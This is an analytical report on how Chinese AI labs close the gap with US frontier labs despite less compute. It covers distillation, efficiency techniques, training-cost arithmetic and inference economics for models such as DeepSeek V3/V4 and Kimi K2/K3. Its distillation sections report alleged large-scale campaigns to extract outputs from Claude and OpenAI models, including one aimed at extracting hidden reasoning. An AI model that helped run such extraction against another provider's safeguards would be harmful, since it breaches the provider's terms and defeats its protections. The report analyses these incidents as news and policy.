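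Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria. Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in total. Even if all of them were grading requests, they would cover about 0.5% of a training run with 30 million attempts. That many grades would be more useful for training or checking a separate DeepSeek grading model than for scoring the run directly.

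### How much distillation helps

In January 2025, DeepSeek tested distillation by using its own reasoning model, R1, as the teacher for several much smaller Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
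| Qwen2.5, 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student, with 32 billion parameters, scored close to its teacher, R1. It needs almost as much arithmetic per token as R1 but only about a twentieth of the memory, since R1 stores 671 billion parameters in total. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, did well on MATH but badly on GPQA. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The 32B student kept 80% of R1's advantage over guessing on GPQA, while the 1.5B student kept only 19%.

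Epoch AI estimates that this kind of distillation needs around 4 billion tokens of data. By the 6ND rule, training a 32-billion-parameter student on that data once takes 7.7 × 10^20 operations, or about one four-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain Kimi K2. Most of the saving comes from the student's developer not having to train the teacher.

The amount of compute that distillation saves depends heavily on the benchmark. Epoch AI found that the distilled Qwen models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA score, and orders of magnitude less than those with the same MATH score. This suggests that distillation transfers some skills far better than others, so a gain on one benchmark is weak evidence of a gain in general ability.

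Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI analysis, therefore looked for evidence across several benchmarks. Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute, outperformed the best open models of its size while using a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so distillation accounts for at most a factor of six there. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's mini models may have several times fewer parameters than the full models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on some other tests, especially those that require much factual recall.

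Ho concludes, weakly, that distillation can make a laboratory's compute go several times as far, but probably not ten times. This could account for a puzzle about the lag. By the earlier estimate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by about 11 months. If distillation multiplies the value of the follower's compute by k, the same calculation gives a lag in years of

log(10/k) / log 12

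A twofold gain gives a lag of 7.8 months, a threefold gain 5.8 months and a sixfold gain 2.5 months. The actual average lag since R1 is five and a half months, so a gain of about threefold would be enough to explain it. That is well within Ho's range, but it doesn't prove that distillation is the reason, because better engineering or a compute gap smaller than tenfold would have the same effect.

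The R1 experiment may also overstate how much followers can learn from closed models. DeepSeek could train the student models on R1's full written reasoning, whereas OpenAI keeps its models' internal reasoning out of the final answer. Lambert told Shao that final answers alone are a less direct source to learn from.

### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. An exchange is a request to Claude together with its reply.

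| Anthropic's statement | Developer | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba, April to June | nearly 29 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million |

*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports the June figure, which Anthropic gave to US senators. ThePrint reports the September figure. The two figures cover overlapping periods, so they shouldn't be added together.

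The February volumes differ enough to affect how much each lab could have gained. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. The total is 25 times the amount needed to distil R1, and Lambert has said that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. If their exchanges were the same length, Moonshot would have obtained about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek just over 1 billion. DeepSeek's total looks too small to explain much of its models' general ability, although it could have helped with particular skills.

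Anthropic says the requests focused on coding, using software tools and multi-step reasoning. When it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to that model within a day. In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live conversations with their own customers to Claude and trained on its replies. If so, they were combining distillation with real usage data, which gave them prompts that closely matched what their customers wanted.

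OpenAI has made accusations too. According to Just Security, it told a US House of Representatives committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, which began in the first week of July 2026, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked a core part of that activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

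A September advisory from US security agencies named six companies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the earliest distillation campaign in it was DeepSeek's, dating back to at least late 2024, shortly before the release of R1.

The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February allegations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba did not respond in June to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold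 back China's technology.

In July, Chinese officials similarly defended distillation to the US Commerce Department as standard practice, AsiaOne reports. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by September China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

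In July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of large-scale covert distillation of American models, including Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable 5 had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, so Moonshot would have needed to train a frontier model in 15 days.

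Xian's reply is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable 5, because pretraining alone takes much longer than two weeks. It is weaker against the claim that distillation helped, since fine-tuning on a few billion tokens can be done in two weeks and Moonshot could have used older Claude models for months beforehand. Other critics told Shen's newspaper or wrote online that officials had offered no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

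Anthropic's numbers deserve some weight because it can see its own traffic and says it traced request data to particular researchers. But it also competes with these companies and campaigns for chip controls, and outsiders can't check how it attributed the requests. More importantly, the number of exchanges measures how much a laboratory collected, which doesn't establish how much its models improved.

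The number of exchanges attributed to each lab doesn't closely match the strength of its models. Anthropic attributes by far the most exchanges to Alibaba, yet Moonshot has the leading open-weight model, and Lambert rates Alibaba's largest models below its small ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because data collected between May and July 2026 would mostly affect later models, and Anthropic's count for Moonshot dates from February. ByteDance's record also suggests that distillation doesn't explain everything. Its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance has remained a leading Chinese developer, but it also has far more money and chips than Moonshot.

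A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Ho's estimate of a several-fold gain fits their account better. That gain is large, but it helps only a laboratory that can already train a strong base model.

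### What distillation can't copy

Models need practice to become good at long tasks, and imitation doesn't replace it. A student trained on a teacher's successful attempts sees few of the errors it will make, so it may not learn to recover from them. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, including the errors. Lambert thinks distillation has therefore become less important as reinforcement learning has taken over more of post-training. In earlier generations, he says, a million examples of a leading model at work might have brought a trailing lab close to the frontier. Now those examples give the lab a head start of perhaps a few months on a new skill, and it still has to build tasks and run the training itself.

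A better teacher doesn't reliably produce a better student either. Lambert says many researchers have tried and failed to improve the best public set of reasoning examples by replacing its old teacher with a newer, stronger model. Nobody knows why, but one possibility is that the students' earlier training resembles the old teacher's style too closely, and that developers would have to redo that stage as well.

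Anyone with enough hardware can run open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and collect as many answers as they like. Lambert and Brand argue that if copying answers were enough, many developers would have caught up with those two models, but they haven't.

Closed laboratories can also keep their best models from potential copiers, who can't train on a model's answers without access to it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview before its launch. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November 2026 that the US government and American laboratories were clamping down on tactics Chinese developers had long relied on, by restricting access to both chips and the output of American models. If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell which restriction was responsible.

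### Papers, hiring and reimplementation

Methods would still spread if distillation stopped. Researchers publish, talk to each other and change employers, and sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1, and some used several times less training compute. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert that it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier, because the team already knows what the result should look like.

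Epoch AI doubts that this makes up for a tenfold difference in compute, partly because ideas and people move in both directions. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, but others have moved from smaller laboratories to larger ones, and most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there. Developers also have to work out which published methods suit their own models. Chinese laboratories told Lambert that some of DeepSeek's published ideas don't improve their models when they try them, because each design depends on the developer's chips, data and serving plans.

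Because Moonshot publishes its weights, Anthropic can learn more from Moonshot than Moonshot can from Anthropic. Anthropic can read Moonshot's technical reports, download Kimi K3 and examine how it works. Moonshot can only send questions to Claude, and Anthropic is trying to prevent that.

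## How far can efficient training and smaller models make up for less compute?

Distillation lets a developer that is behind learn from a stronger model. A developer short of chips can also try to get more capability out of each operation. Chinese open-weight developers have published a great deal about how they do this. Most of their methods save between a tenth and a half of the compute or chip time, and the savings add up. But a rival with ten times the chips can use nearly all of these methods too.

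### Sparser mixtures of experts

The sparsity of a mixture of experts is the number of experts in a layer divided by the number that process each token. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, a sparsity of 32. Kimi K2 uses 8 of 384, which gives 48, and Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896, which gives 56.

Moonshot measured the benefit in a series of test models. According to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese guide to the K2 report, a model with a sparsity of 48 reached the same loss with 1.69 times less compute than one with a sparsity of 8. It used 1.39 times less than a model with a sparsity of 16 and 1.15 times less than one with a sparsity of 32. Doubling the sparsity from 8 to 16, or from 16 to 32, therefore cuts compute by about 17% but nearly doubles the memory the experts take up.

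Very sparse models are also harder to train. A router tends to favour a few experts early on, those experts learn faster, and the rest get too few tokens to learn anything. DeepSeek-V3 counters this by adding a small bias to each expert's score. It lowers the bias by a fixed step when the expert is overloaded and raises it when the expert is idle. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that with nearly a thousand experts, fixed steps either overshoot or correct too slowly. K3's training software instead calculates the right bias directly from the scores in the latest batch.

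### Low-precision arithmetic

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic roughly halves the chip time, though the number of operations stays the same. The drawback is that 8-bit numbers are rounded more coarsely, because each can take only 256 values. When a large group of numbers share a scale and one of them is huge, many of the small ones are rounded to zero.

DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in 8-bit arithmetic. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how it limited the loss of precision. The software divides the numbers into groups of 128 or blocks of 128 by 128 and gives each its own scale, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own group. It also regularly transfers running totals to 32-bit precision and keeps sensitive parts, including the router and the attention calculation, in higher precision. In tests on two models, the error relative to 16-bit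 training stayed below 0.25%, according to the survey *DeepSeek* (2025).

### The Muon optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns the measured error into changes to the weights. AdamW, the standard choice for nearly a decade, sets the step for each weight separately, based on how large that weight's recent error signals were. Muon treats a whole matrix of weights at once. It keeps a running average M of the recent error signals, which can be written as

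M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V describe directions and Σ holds the strength of the signal along each. Muon discards Σ and uses UVᵀ as the update. If the signal is 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, following M would move the weights a hundred times as far along the first. Muon moves them equally far along both, so weak but consistent signals also get learned. Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so the software approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

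Estimates of how much Muon saves over AdamW vary widely. *Muon* (2025) found that the method reached a given loss with 48% to 52% of the operations AdamW needed, while *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that it needed only 10% to 15% fewer tokens. Part of the difference may come from how carefully each team tuned AdamW, because a badly tuned baseline exaggerates a new method's advantage.

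Muon can also make a large model's attention scores grow until training becomes unstable. For *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot added a step that limits those scores, and it reports training on 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden jumps in loss. Z.ai and DeepSeek have since adopted Muon, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

### Cleaner and rewritten data

Filtering removes text that teaches the model little, such as duplicated or automatically generated web pages. Two South Korean developers give recent examples. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes selecting 10 trillion tokens from a pool of 20 trillion by quality and rarity. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model with 688 billion parameters on about 8.5 trillion tokens (8.2 trillion of them in pretraining), fewer than its predecessor was trained on. Both models are competitive with other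 open-weight models, but their developers also changed the model designs, so the results don't isolate the effect of the data.

Moonshot tested rewritten text more directly for K2. With about the same amount of training, the model scored 23.8% on a test of factual questions after training on the same passages ten times, and 28.9% after training once on each of ten different rewordings. Rewriting helps most when good text is scarce, but it also takes compute.

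### Small models trained for longer

DeepMind's 2022 scaling law implies that a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model with about 20 training tokens per parameter. This ratio is named after Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

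Training a smaller model on more data means it takes less compute to use, but more to train. By DeepMind's formula, a model half the optimal size needs about 2.4 times the tokens to reach the same loss, which raises the training compute by 21%. A model a quarter of the optimal size needs 11.5 times the tokens and 2.9 times the compute. Below roughly a tenth of the optimal size, no amount of data is enough, because the part of the loss that comes from limited size exceeds the target.

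The table shows how much the ratio depends on which parameters one counts. It includes *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a small model with an extreme ratio. The compute figures use the 6ND rule and cover only pretraining.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
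| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 15 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 | 110 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 670 | 21 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 688 billion | 8.2 trillion | 250 | 12 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| AliceAI 80B | 3 billion | 80 billion | 17.5 trillion | 5,800 | 220 | 3.2 × 10^23 |

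All six models were trained on far more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends for their active parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 and V4 Pro follow the rule almost exactly when total parameters are counted. Neither count is clearly right, because DeepMind fitted the rule to dense models. V4 Flash and AliceAI 80B exceed the rule on either count, so their developers gave up some training efficiency to make them cheap to run.

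### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that comes to $5.576 million. On the company's cluster of 2,048 chips, the training would take about 57 days.

DeepSeek had warned against comparing this figure with the total budgets of American laboratories, as many people later did, because it leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". It also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning the cluster. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, eleven times the headline figure. According to Heise's *DeepSeek*, a German news report, the $5.6 million was probably only a small part of the total cost.

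The number is credible, though, as the cost of a final training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's published size and predicts 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. It concludes that V3's design still follows the known scaling laws.

The best public comparison for DeepSeek's V3 is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on a similar number of tokens. Willison puts Meta's run at 30.84 million chip-hours, eleven times DeepSeek's, yet V3 matched or beat Llama on most tests. Both runs averaged about 330 trillion operations per second per chip, based on dividing each model's operations by its chip-hours. DeepSeek didn't get more work out of each chip than Meta did, even though it used 8-bit arithmetic. Without 8-bit arithmetic, its slower connections might have left it well behind. Nearly all of the elevenfold difference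 came from V3's mixture of experts, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama is a dense model that uses all 405 billion.

The comparison shows how much Meta lost by choosing a dense model, but it is not much evidence of how DeepSeek compared with closed laboratories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months after V3, used ten times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate, but it was also a stronger model. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* credits DeepSeek with engineering that only three to five other laboratories had done well, which means that several competitors already had the same skills.

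### What DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 added

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Pro and the smaller Flash, which better demonstrates efficiency. Flash used about three-quarters of V3's pretraining compute and has about a third as many active parameters. Its base model outscored that of DeepSeek-V3.2, an improved V3, on 17 of 24 benchmarks. V3.2 scored higher on several others, including a programming test (63.9% against 56.8%). DeepSeek credits a combination of better architecture, data and training methods, but did not measure how much each contributed.

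DeepSeek also fused the calculations in the expert layers with the transfer of data between chips, so the chips spend less time waiting. With this change, the models generate attempts for reinforcement learning up to 1.96 times as fast. DeepSeek published the code. The V4 models store their expert weights in 4 bits, but current chips run the mixed 4-bit and 8-bit calculation no faster than an 8-bit one. DeepSeek expects future hardware could make this calculation a third more efficient.

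In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot reports that better architecture, data and training methods together made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K2 a year earlier. One of the changes, called attention residuals, lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers' results instead of adding them all equally. Models with this feature matched standard ones trained with 25% more compute, according to *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka puts the training overhead at about 4%.

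If such gains multiply, attention residuals account for a factor of 1.25 in the overall 2.5, leaving a factor of 2 for everything else. K3's greater sparsity can explain only a few percent of that, judging by Moonshot's measurements for K2. Most of the rest must come from the new attention design, the data and many smaller adjustments. Muon does not count towards the 2.5 because K2 already used it, although Moonshot refined it for K3.

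### How fast does training become cheaper?

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) uses the common estimate that the compute needed to develop a given capability falls threefold each year. In December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a faster fall, about sixfold a year. They put models on a single scale built from many benchmarks, much like the ECI, and estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given score was falling. Their figure includes anything other than compute that raises scores, such as better data and post-training. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain in a year is close to the lower estimate, but it comes from one laboratory and mostly reflects pretraining.

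The densing law suggests an even faster pace. Researchers at Tsinghua University define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a family of reference models, all trained the same way, would need to reach the same benchmark scores. A model with 4 billion parameters that matches a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. The researchers found that the highest density among open-weight models had doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly an elevenfold increase each year.

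This law is about model size, and it overstates how fast training gets cheaper. By DeepMind's formula, a developer can quadruple a model's density by training a model a quarter of the size on 11.5 times as much data, but the training run then costs nearly three times as much. The law better describes how quickly a given ability becomes available on cheaper hardware.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on tests of science and general knowledge, a composite index and human votes. A top consumer card has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of about 40 billion parameters in 4-bit form, with room left for the text it is processing. With no limit on size, open-weight models have trailed by about five and a half months since early 2025, so having to fit on a home computer adds perhaps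 another half-year to the lag. Epoch AI does not appear to have updated the estimate in 2026. The best open-weight models have grown much larger since then, and even DeepSeek's V4 Flash would take up 142 gigabytes at 4 bits.

### What smaller models lose

Small models are weakest at recalling facts. The two V4 base models show this clearly because DeepSeek trained them on almost the same amount of text and tested them in the same way.

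| Benchmark | Tests | V4 Flash | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| MMLU | General academic questions | 88.7% | 90.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic questions | 68.3% | 73.5% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Recall of obscure facts | 30.1% | 55.2% |
| FACTS Parametric | Recall of facts | 33.9% | 62.6% |

DeepSeek's Pro model has nearly six times as many parameters as Flash and recalls almost twice as many facts, but is barely better at school mathematics. A model can apply one method to many problems, but it has to store each obscure fact separately. After post-training, Flash matched Pro on some reasoning tests when DeepSeek let it think for longer, which uses up part of the compute saved by using a smaller model. Flash still did worse than Pro on the hardest agent tasks.

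*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an open-weight model with 375 billion parameters. The model came close to closed models on agent tasks and beat some of them on individual tests. All three closed models in the comparison answered more factual questions correctly, and the report lists expert-level scientific reasoning as the main gap. But when it lacked the answer, the smaller model was much less likely to make one up. Training can teach a model to decline questions it can't answer, and a search tool can supply many missing facts, so poor recall matters less for an agent with internet access than for a model without it.

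These results make the consumer-card finding less impressive than it sounds, because a small model can match the average test score of last year's frontier models and still have far less knowledge.

### Do efficiency gains favour laboratories with less compute?

Efficiency closes a compute gap only if the follower gains more from it than the leader. Epoch AI points out that if both sides benefit equally from a technique, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. DeepSeek-V3 therefore doesn't justify the conclusion some people drew from it, that clever engineering had made large computing budgets unnecessary.

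Closed laboratories probably benefit from published efficiency methods as much as open-weight developers do, because both can read the same reports. Open-weight developers borrow heavily from one another, which spares each of them many experiments. K3 uses a method of compressing attention that DeepSeek introduced, K3.1 Pro adds another from DeepSeek, and AliceAI 80B combines DeepSeek's method of balancing experts with Moonshot's attention design and attention residuals.

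Some gains are also larger for bigger runs. Epoch AI gives the transformer, the design behind all these models, as an example of a method whose advantage grew with training compute. Muon's advantage may also grow with scale, but less. In the study that found a saving of about half, the saving rose slightly with model size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* found that Muon's advantage held steady or grew with the number of tokens processed per step, which is usually higher in large runs.

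A shortage of chips can arguably encourage innovation, because a laboratory with few chips has to look for savings that a better-supplied one can ignore, and a failed experiment wastes less compute in a small run than in one many times larger. DeepSeek took risks with an unusually sparse design and 8-bit training, while Meta, with far more chips, built a conventional dense model. The former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, called V3 an impressive display of "research and engineering under resource constraints".

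This argument relies on published work, but closed laboratories may have found the same savings earlier and not published them. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took under 10^26 operations suggests that at least one well-supplied laboratory cares a great deal about efficiency. Scarcity probably makes open-weight developers better at using what they have, but the evidence doesn't show that they find savings faster than their closed competitors.

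Shared progress can still shorten the lag, even when it leaves the compute gap unchanged. The earlier estimate of an 11-month lag for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute assumed that training gets three times cheaper each year. With Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate, and the follower's compute still growing fourfold a year, the lag is

log 10 / log 24 ≈ 0.72 years

or just under nine months. Both laboratories simply move faster along the same path. Getting from nine months to the observed five and a half takes a further 2.3-fold advantage that the leader doesn't share, which distillation could supply.

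### Why Moonshot chose a larger model

Moonshot's strategy suggests that it doesn't expect efficiency alone to make up for less compute. Its K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. That is more than three times as many active parameters as K2 and twice as many as V4 Pro. According to the commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot reasoned that open-weight developers had improved reinforcement learning and long reasoning quickly, but most of their base models had stayed at around a trillion parameters. If they all kept applying similar post-training to similar base models, their results would converge while closed laboratories pulled further ahead.

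K3's pretraining would take 9.7 × 10^24 operations if it used as many tokens as K2's, and 2.1 × 10^25 if it used as many as V4 Pro's. That is three to seven times K2's compute. With the 2.5-fold efficiency gain, it would be equivalent to using K2's recipe with 8 to 17 times the compute. Most 2026 Claude models stayed under 10^26 operations, and K3's estimated total is a tenth to a fifth of that figure, so the gap between K3's final training run and those of some Claude models may already be less than tenfold.

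K3, the larger model, was a clear improvement over Kimi K2.6, which was three months older. It scored more than 6 ECI points higher, a gain that usually takes the frontier about five months. Larger models don't always score higher, since V4 Pro is larger than K2.6 but scored slightly lower. R1 had been a bargain version of a closed model, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's launch announcement, recommends running K3 on at least 64 connected chips.

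## What does it cost to run a very large model?

Moonshot advises running Kimi K3 on at least 64 connected chips mainly because it is hard to move the weights from memory to the chips' arithmetic units fast enough, and to have enough users to share each transfer. The amount of calculation matters little, since one modern chip can do the arithmetic for thousands of K3's tokens a second.

### Reading the prompt, then writing the answer

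A model handles each request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip processes many of them together and uses each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. In the second, called decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. If the chip is serving only one user during decode, it uses each weight it fetches for only one multiplication and one addition per token.

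An AI chip keeps the model's weights in fast memory next to the processor. Nvidia's H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from this memory and perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Kimi K2's 32 billion active parameters take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits. To generate one token, an H100 would spend 19 milliseconds reading them and 0.065 milliseconds on the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units would sit idle more than 99% of the time. K2 is too big for one H100, but dividing it among several chips doesn't change the ratio. At $2 per chip-hour, a million tokens would cost about $10.60, compared with less than 4 cents if arithmetic were the only limit.

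Operators recover most of the difference by batching, which means computing the next token for many requests together, so that each read of the weights serves all of them. Decode still uses the hardware less well than prefill. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), an Epoch AI study, puts decode's utilisation at a third to a fifth of prefill's at practical speeds. Prices reflect this difference, with Moonshot charging $3 per million tokens for new input to K3 and $15 per million for output.

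Operators can also get more than one token from each reading. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass. If the large model accepts each drafted token with 80% probability, a five-token draft yields about 3.4 tokens per pass by Erdil's formula. The checking rule keeps the output probabilities the same as the large model's own. Erdil estimates that the method can double the speed at the same cost per token.

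### The stored attention state

Batching doesn't help with one large part of the memory traffic, reading the KV cache. To produce a token, each attention layer compares the current token with the earlier ones in the conversation, using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. The software stores these lists in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them at every step. Each conversation has its own cache, so a larger batch means more cache to read.

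In a conventional design, the cache grows with every token by

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, needs 2 × 88 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes of cache per token, or about 360 kilobytes. After 100,000 tokens the cache takes up 36 gigabytes, and the chips must read all of it again for each new token. Erdil calculates that this reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens on H100s, however many users share the weights.

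DeepSeek has reduced this cost in several ways. One is latent attention, used in V3, which stores one compressed list of 512 numbers per layer instead of separate keys and values for 128 heads, a 64-fold reduction. This requires about four times as much attention arithmetic during decode, but it is usually worthwhile because the chip has spare arithmetic capacity at that stage.

In 2025, V3.2 added sparse attention. A small scoring component selects the earlier tokens that matter for the current one, and the layer reads only their cache entries. V4 also compresses the cache. Some layers merge groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries, then select among those entries. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and read all the entries. Every layer also keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, for a text of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of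 the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs, even though V4 Pro has more active parameters.

DeepSeek shrank the cache further in September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model in which several layers share one cache and each number in it takes 4 bits. The part of the cache that grows with the conversation shrinks to 890 bytes per token.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
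|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's first model | 390 KB | 39 GB |
| Mistral Large 2 | 360 KB | 36 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 KB | 6 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 3.6 KB | 0.36 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.09 GB |

These savings are valuable for agents because a coding agent may call the model hundreds of times in one task, and each call repeats the whole history so far. An operator that keeps the cache on disk between calls can skip most of the prefill. In its Kimi announcement, Moonshot reports a cache hit rate above 90% for coding work and charges $0.30 per million tokens for cached input, a tenth of the normal rate. At a 90% hit rate, the average input price falls from $3 to $0.57 per million tokens. V4.1 Flash also halves the computation needed to read new input, because most of the prompt's tokens pass through only the lower half of the network. The model uses 8 billion parameters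 for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

### How many requests fill a batch?

For a batch of b requests, a chip spends p × N / B seconds reading the weights. N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter and B the memory bandwidth. The arithmetic takes 2 × N × b / C seconds, where C is the chip's operations per second. With few requests, the reading takes longer, and adding a request costs almost nothing. With many, the arithmetic takes longer, and another request only makes everyone wait. The two times are equal at

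b* = (p / 2) × (C / B)

At 16 bits, p is 2, so the first factor is 1. An H100 then balances at 989 / 3.35, or about 295 requests. The size of a dense model doesn't change this number, because it affects both times equally.

A mixture of experts needs a much larger batch. Different tokens go to different experts, so a big batch uses all of them and the chips must read all the weights. The arithmetic still involves only the active parameters. The balance point therefore rises by the ratio of total to active parameters:

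b* = (p / 2) × (C / B) × (total / active)

For Kimi K2, with 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, that gives 295 × 31.25, or about 9,200 requests.

Small batches are especially wasteful for such a model. The German AI company Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that, at first, the number of weights the chips must load grows almost in proportion to the number of requests, because each request uses its own experts. If each token picks one in every s experts at random (s is 48 for K2), a batch of b tokens uses a share 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b of the experts.

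| Requests in the batch | Share of K2's experts in use | Expert weights read per request, relative to one user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 100% |
| 10 | 19% | 91% |
| 100 | 88% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 5% |

When a server processes ten users' requests together, it can read a dense model's weights once for all ten, which cuts the reading per request by 90%. For K2, a sparse model, the reading of expert weights per request falls by only 9%, because the requests mostly use different experts. A service therefore needs heavy traffic before a sparse model's smaller amount of arithmetic lowers its bills.

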